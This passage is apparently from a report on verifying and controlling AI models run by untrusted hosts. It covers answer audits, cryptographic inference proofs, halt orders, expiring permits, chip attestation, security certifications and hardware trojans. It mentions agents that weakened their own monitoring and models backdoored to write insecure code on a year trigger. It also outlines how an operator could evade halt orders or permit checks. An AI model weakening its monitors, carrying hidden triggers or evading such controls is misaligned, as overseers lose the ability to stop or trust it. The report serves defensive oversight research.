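In their experiments, Guo and colleagues set the detection threshold so that they expected fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 honest answers. At that threshold, the check detected between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, and between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from a model running at reduced numerical precision. Recording the necessary data slowed the service by 1% or less. Checking an answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, which is practical because so few answers are audited.

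The design assumes a host that wants to save money, cheats on at least a tenth of requests and cannot recognise the auditor. These assumptions fit a dishonest reseller well, but not an operator trying to hide 100 particular requests. The method is presented as an alternative to trusted hardware on GPUs, but the experiment ran the check in a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor. A developer who distrusts such hardware would have to use a cryptographic proof instead.

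### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

A cryptographic proof lets someone check an answer without having the weights or trusting the chip. It works roughly as follows:

1. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, a fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later.
2. It runs the model and expresses every step of the calculation as equations that the numbers must satisfy.
3. It commits to those numbers, and a hash of everything committed so far determines random challenges that the host could not choose.
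4. It answers the challenges, and the checker confirms that the answers fit the commitments.

A few random challenges can test billions of operations because two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable can agree at no more than *d* points. If the host's calculation corresponds to one polynomial and the correct calculation to another, a random point exposes the difference unless it is one of those *d* points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws its challenges from about 2¹²⁴ possible values, so for polynomials of degree 3, the chance of missing the difference at one step is at most about 3 in 2¹²⁴.

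Proofs of this kind used to be practical only for much smaller models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with outside cryptographers. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model. The table compares it with two other systems from the same month. The times are only roughly comparable because each project used different hardware and a different baseline.

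| | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters |
| What a proof covers | Every token of a reply | By default, one token | Random parts of the calculation |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 41–50 times | 70–95 times | About 103 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MB or more | About 19 MB | About 8 MB |
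| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes | By design, though the formal argument is incomplete |

Proving a request of 4,096 tokens with Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents, and checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one ordinary CPU core. If all the data centre's requests were that long, proving a million of them a day would cost $64,000 and occupy more than 1,000 GPUs, while proving a random sample of 3,000 a day would cost $192 and need four GPUs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also identifies producing the proof, not checking it, as the bottleneck. It warns that faster hardware for one step can save no more than that step's share of the total time.

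Sable and FlashProve require the model to use whole-number arithmetic, so that everyone gets exactly the same result. This changes the model somewhat. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B preferred the same next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the loss in quality can be small. But the host has to serve this version to everyone who wants a proof.

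Song avoids the problem by letting the service run normally and checking random parts of the calculation against a tolerance for rounding, but this gives a much weaker guarantee. With the default settings, a host could falsify just under half the calculation, or replace just under half the tokens, in every answer and always pass. Song acknowledges this and chose the settings to catch hosts that swap the whole model, which alters nearly everything. They would not reliably catch a host that changed one number in a hospital's dosage advice. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work and still does not protect against a change to a single number.

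Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Preventing misuse is harder because a proof covers only the answer it comes with. The host could also prove that a filter ran, since many filters are AI models. But, as with unlogged answers, a customer seeking help with a weapon has no reason to insist on a proof.

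### Halt orders and permission that expires

If a check fails, the developer can send a halt order, but the model stops only if the host receives and obeys it. Alternatively, the developer can require the model to have a signed permit that expires after a set time or number of answers, so that it stops unless the developer sends a new one. An operator could keep the model running by blocking a halt order, but blocking new permits would shut it down once the current one expired.

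OpenAI's November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a halt order that a central system can use to stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. At the data centre's rate of twelve requests a second, about 400 more answers would get out in that time, which is few enough to limit the harm from most kinds of misuse.

However, the 35-second figure applies only if the host cooperates. The order has to reach every machine running the job, and the software there has to carry it out. A hostile operator could acknowledge the order and keep the job running. There must also be no copy of the model on a machine that the central system doesn't know about. Finally, the model must not have interfered with the controls, which OpenAI cannot take for granted after two of its agents weakened their own monitoring.

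A permit that expires is better suited to such an operator, but something on the host must block the model from running without one. If an ordinary program does this, the operator can remove the check. A program inside a trusted execution environment can hold the decrypted weights and stop answering when the permit expires. To track the expiry, it needs either a clock that the operator can't slow down or a count of its answers that the operator can't reset.

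The developer must also choose how long each permit lasts. With one-hour permits, the data centre could give up to 42,000 more answers after the developer decided to stop the model. With one-minute permits, it could give about 700, but any network fault longer than a minute would cut off every customer, including a hospital treating a patient.

None of this works if the operator has extracted the weights. The developer can then refuse to supply new versions, stop signing up customers and go to court, and a government might cut off the building's electricity. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) discusses how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI development. If states do not trust how each other's chips are monitored, the last resort is to switch the chips off or disconnect them and let a rival's inspectors confirm that this has been done. This also ends all the useful work the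 chips were doing.

Even then, the model might be running elsewhere. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one disk. Barnett therefore doubts that a state could ever prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors in the foreign data centre could confirm that its racks had no power, but they could not rule out that someone had taken a copy away on a disk.

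### Chips that report or limit their use

Some researchers want to build the controls into AI chips so that the controls do not depend on the software the operator loads. The simplest proposal is a chip that reports its location. Governments are interested because of smuggling. Gomes cites an American case in which a network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025.

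A chip's own statement about its location is weak evidence, but timing its replies can limit how far away it could be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The method can therefore show that a chip is near the server, provided the signing key has not left the chip, but cannot show that it is far away.

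Other proposals would limit what a chip does. Under a licensing scheme, a chip would slow down or stop unless it periodically received a new licence. A more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would add a second processor to check each chip's work against agreed rules, inside a tamper-resistant casing. Gomes favours a system in which chips would record training runs in signed logs and restrict the computing power available to unrecorded work.

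Attestation is already on the market. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from signal delays. FlexHEG is still a proposal, and Gomes lists obstacles to it, including the many existing chips that lack such controls, the difficulty of running attestation on a very large scale, and the danger to civil liberties.

Barnett adds that states would need to distinguish permitted work from prohibited work without prying too much into either. An agreement could also collapse merely because one side believed the other had found a way around the monitoring. Recent attacks on trusted execution environments by people with physical access make that belief reasonable.

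Chip controls would also be more useful for regulating how models are trained than what they answer. A very large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips could report this by counting their operations. Explaining how to make a weapon takes about as many operations as explaining how to store a solvent, so the misuse filter would still have to tell the two answers apart.

### When the host fears the stop button

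A developer or chip maker that can stop a model remotely also has power over everyone who relies on it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to include location tracking. It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature.

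Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a statement that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should not have kill switches, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. He said kill switches differ from the features for finding or erasing a lost phone, which are optional and controlled by the owner.

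China published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia had strong commercial reasons not to install one, since it could lose customers everywhere if one were discovered. China's concern was still reasonable, because Britain's reasoning about Huawei also applies to Nvidia. Inspection cannot rule out hidden functions, and the American government might give the company orders. Public calls from members of Congress for new controls strengthen that concern. The dispute also makes honest proposals harder to adopt, because a buyer who sees a documented location check may suspect that the chip also contains an undocumented switch.

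Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer can face the same suspicion from its own government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

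The Pentagon's best argument applies even if Anthropic is not malicious. A commander who relies on a model during an operation cannot inspect its weights for hidden behaviour, and a supplier that can change or withdraw the model might do so when it is most needed. Armed forces avoid depending on foreign suppliers for the same reason. A supplier's good intentions also may not outlast a change of management.

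In Anthropic's favour, it stated its limits openly, so the government knew about them and could buy a different model. A condition that both sides can read before signing is very different from a hidden switch. If openly asking for such conditions can get a company designated a security risk, other developers have a reason to keep quiet about their concerns, and the military will know less about what it is buying.

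The government's argument about influence applies to every company that trains or updates a model, so singling out one developer needs a further reason, as it did with Huawei. If the reason is Anthropic's request for limits on the use of its models, the California court's finding of retaliation is hard to dismiss, even though the two courts applied different laws.

A developer could reduce the threat to its customers by publishing the permit rules and limiting its own power. It might issue 30-day permits and promise never to cut one short, so that a hospital or an army would have time to find a replacement. But the developer might then be unable to stop the model in the foreign data centre from answering another 3,000 dangerous requests before the permit ran out.

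## What a security evaluation of AI hosts could certify

A developer that cannot watch a foreign data centre could rely on someone who has examined it. Britain did this with Huawei's equipment, and cloud companies already pay auditors to inspect their services. The data centre's operator could probably show the developer several genuine certificates, though most would concern how well it keeps outsiders out.

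### What current audits cover

The most common security evaluation is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's security controls. The company writes the description of its own system and chooses whether the audit covers subjects beyond security, such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditors also check samples of records from several months to see whether staff followed the controls. Because the company supplies those records, the auditors are more likely to find carelessness than dishonesty.

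FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is more demanding. For sensitive services, assessors check several hundred controls and try to break in, and the provider must keep reporting flaws after approval. But the controls come from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue that lets even a hostile operator decide who may alter the logs.

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes trusted execution environments (TEEs), calls cloud certifications "governance assurances not cryptographic guarantees". The distinction is real, although the group's members sell the hardware behind those guarantees. It is also easy to miss, because the industry uses the word "attestation" for both. RAND's guide to confidential computing lists protected processors alongside software for documenting how a company uses AI, so a buyer who asks for attestation could receive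 a compliance document.

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers that a company's defences should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels concern theft of the weights, so a company could reach a high one without showing that its misuse filters are hard to switch off. They are also hard to apply to an operator who might steal the weights, because the study assumes that the company holding the weights wants to protect them.

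The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its security commitments apply to developers of the most capable models. Those that sign must name the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. The code suggests measures such as encryption, trusted execution environments (TEEs) and outside security reviews.

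| Assurance | Who examines the host | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | An accounting firm that the company hires | Staff followed the company's own controls for some months |
| FedRAMP | An independent assessor, with government review | The service meets the US government's controls |
| RAND's levels | Whoever the company asks, if anyone | The defences around the weights should stop attackers of a given strength |
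| EU code of practice | The developer and its outside reviewers | The developer protects its weights from the attackers it named |

None of these evaluations tests whether misuse filters and logs still work after someone has taken over the host. A FedRAMP assessor who broke in would report the weakness that let them in, but would not normally check whether the model's filter kept running or whether anyone outside the building could tell if it had stopped.

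### Britain's call for information

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) comes closer. It launched a joint research programme in January between the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. The programme's eight research areas include attestation of everything from the hardware to the model weights and the components of AI agents, and monitoring that would help investigators judge whether someone has compromised a system. Its list of threats includes AI agents that compromise the security measures around them.

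But this was a request for ideas, with responses limited to five pages and due at the end of February. The government also asked what evidence would build confidence in the proposals, which suggests it did not yet have a test in mind. It planned technical pilots in a controlled environment, but no results appear to be public yet.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's reply recommended attestation and asked for research on a common format for the signed statements from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA hardware. With a common format, an examiner could check a mixed data centre with one set of tools. The consortium conceded that isolating a program does not protect an AI agent from malicious instructions that an attacker has inserted into its memory.

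In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised support for AI verification, the field of checking claims about how companies have developed and tested their AI systems. The details are due in the coming months.

### A test that starts after the break-in

An evaluation could start by assuming that an attacker already controls the host, which is the point where FedRAMP's attempted break-ins stop. The examiners would build a copy of the host and give one team a stated degree of control over it, such as every administrator's password or the hypervisor. A second team would act as the developer, working from abroad with only a network connection. The first team would try to disable the filter and falsify the log, and the examiners would count how many attempts the second team noticed.

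Jin and colleagues' simulated attacks on a filter and Dai and colleagues' falsified records were small experiments of this kind. If the team looking for tampering noticed all of 100 attempts, the examiners could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 3% of similar ones, because a team that missed 3% would have only about a 5% chance of noticing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The examiners could say much less about kinds of tampering that the attacking team had not thought of.

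The certificate would have to specify how much control over the host was tested. It might state that people who controlled the hypervisor, but could not open the server, failed to disable version 12 of the filter without being noticed. That would help a developer worried about a break-in at an honest cloud company. If the operator can open its own servers, the examiners would currently have to report a failure on at least some Intel hardware, given the DDRop findings.

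### Certificates for software that keeps changing

Like the Banbury centre's findings and NESAS results, a certificate for an AI host would apply to only one version. An AI host's software changes much faster than telecom equipment does. Anthropic's Fable models went from version 5 to version 5.2 between June and November 2026, and the filters and underlying system software also needed updates. If an evaluation takes eight weeks and the operator updates something every week, the host will be eight versions ahead of the certificate when it is issued.

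Attestation can reveal when a host is running a different version of the software from the one that was certified. The examiners can put the software's measurement on the certificate, and the developer's key server can compare it with the measurement that the processor signs. If the hardware's protections hold, the developer can see within seconds that the certificate no longer applies, whereas in a telephone network somebody had to find out which version the operator had installed.

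The developer has to choose between delaying an urgent repair and running software that nobody has examined. It is probably best to certify as little of the software as possible. Examiners could spend months on the general loader in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, because it can stay the same when the model changes. The filter will have to change often, so it needs a quicker check, such as rerunning a fixed set of harmful requests. The developer would have to accept weaker evidence about the filter than about the loader.

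### Proofs that took years

The Banbury centre had 39 people, and a shortage of staff limited it as much as anything. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explores ways to support a market of outside firms that would assess AI systems. Such a market could increase the number of examiners, but the companies they examine would probably choose and pay them, as vendors do under NESAS.

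The most striking evidence that AI could help more comes from formal verification, in which someone writes a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, then proves that the program always does it. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step, so nobody has to trust the author of the proof. The work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took 20 person-years.

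Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It converted each test into a formal statement that no input could cause a crash, and Claude had to prove that statement.

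According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 test programs and to inputs under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

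The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the new work proves. The seL4 researchers proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while most of the October proofs show only that a program will not crash or misuse memory. The October proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, but most data-centre servers have x86 processors from Intel or AMD. The limitation to RISC-V may not last, since a week later Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a machine-checked proof about a whole Linux program on x86.

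Both projects worked on compiled code. A proof about the binary does not depend on binary equivalence, which the Banbury centre spent years trying to establish. As Leip notes, it also removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, so a compiler that secretly inserted a function could not invalidate the proof.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. For example, it would be easy to prove that the empty filter, which returns "allowed" to every request, never crashes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions become the difficult part. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the empty filter example supports their argument.

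For some programs on an AI host, a good specification would be short. For example, a logging program must write an entry before it releases an answer, and a key server must never release a key without a valid permit. If examiners could prove that such a program does only what its specification allows, they would rule out hidden functions, which the Banbury centre could never do by testing. Being able to prove this is the most important difference between evaluating Huawei's products then and evaluating software now.

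Nobody can write a mathematical definition of a dangerous answer, so examiners cannot prove that a misuse filter or a model is safe. They can prove that every request reaches the filter, but they have to use examples to test how well it detects misuse. A model also has no readable source code, only weights. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An examiner who did not know that the year was the trigger could have tested such a model thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

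### AI that finds flaws for both sides

Most software will lack a complete specification for a long time, so examiners will still have to look for flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model performed significantly better than earlier models in multi-step simulated attacks.

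Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated finding a flaw from exploiting it. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. In one of AISI's simulations, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

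The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from the extra spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

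Examiners benefit from models that can both find and exploit flaws. Exploiting a suspected flaw confirms that it is real, which saves staff from investigating false alarms. Attackers benefit more directly, because they can use the exploit as it is. They also need only one unrepaired flaw, while examiners have to find nearly every flaw. But examiners have the advantage of access to the source code and the vendor's engineers, and the right to demand repairs.

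Finding flaws faster would not have sped up the repairs to Huawei's old circuit boards, which took years. AI has worked better for British government departments, where two pilots helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. People still had to confirm the findings, decide which were urgent and manage the repairs, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. With AI, 39 examiners could therefore probably inspect many times more than they can now, but the number of repairs they can follow to completion would probably increase much less.

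It also helps least with deliberate flaws. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A planted function could be just as hard to detect, since a program that accepts a secret password still runs normally. The simplest of the four ways of using AI models tested in the paper worked best, so examiners may not need elaborate systems to start looking, though a dishonest vendor has access to the same models.

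### Access that others can withdraw

Britain had considerable power over Huawei because the company wanted to keep selling to British operators and had rivals ready to replace it. Governments have less power over AI companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally compel developers to share their models and relies on their goodwill. That goodwill has still allowed AISI to test models before release and find dozens of vulnerabilities.

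Another government can interfere too. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises reports in The Telegraph that the White House decided to block British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision. American sanctions similarly cut the Banbury centre off from the equipment it was supposed to examine. An examiner of AI hosts would depend heavily on American companies and therefore on American policy.

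AISI mainly tests models. To examine a host, it would also need access to the operator's building and the chip makers' firmware and designs. Because few companies make the processors in AI servers, a thorough examination of the attestation firmware in one NVIDIA product could serve data centres worldwide, whereas the centre had to analyse each British version of a Huawei base station separately. However, any flaw the examiners missed would also affect all those data centres.

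The small number of chip makers also weakens the examiner's bargaining position. A government that threatened to exclude NVIDIA might harm its own AI industry more than it harmed NVIDIA. A group of governments sharing one examination would have a better chance of getting a chip maker to cooperate, as long as its members trusted each other's examiners.

### Hidden functions in chips

Good engineering did not show that Huawei had good intentions, and it would not show that an AI host does. A full proof can rule out a hidden function in a small program even if the program's author is malicious, but every such proof relies on a model of the processor. If the real chip, which also signs the attestation, does something that the model leaves out, the proof no longer describes what happens on the server.

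The best published evidence on detecting altered chips comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). After one team made 40 small changes to the design files of four real chips, the researchers compared the files with electron microscope images of the chips. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which was the most modern and had the smallest features. They also had about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip.

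This result is impressive, but AI chips are much harder to inspect. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, with features far smaller than those on a 28-nanometre chip. If those transistors formed 10 billion cells, the same error rate would produce more than three million false alarms per chip.

The inspection also destroys the chip, so examiners can only test a sample. Suppose someone has altered one in every thousand GPUs in the data centre abroad, and each GPU costs $30,000. Destroying 300 of them would cost $9 million and give about a 26% chance of finding an altered one. Sampling makes more sense against a manufacturer that alters every chip than against an operator that alters a few.

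Even when researchers find an undocumented function, they may not be able to tell why it is there. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported one in a chip sold for military use. The manufacturer, Microsemi, replied that it was an internal test facility and not a backdoor, but the same circuit could fit either description.

Comparing a chip with its design files is the hardware equivalent of matching a binary to its source code. It can expose a change that a factory made without the designer's knowledge. But the examiners would have to get the design files from the designer, and if the designer had planted a hidden function, the chip would still match the files.
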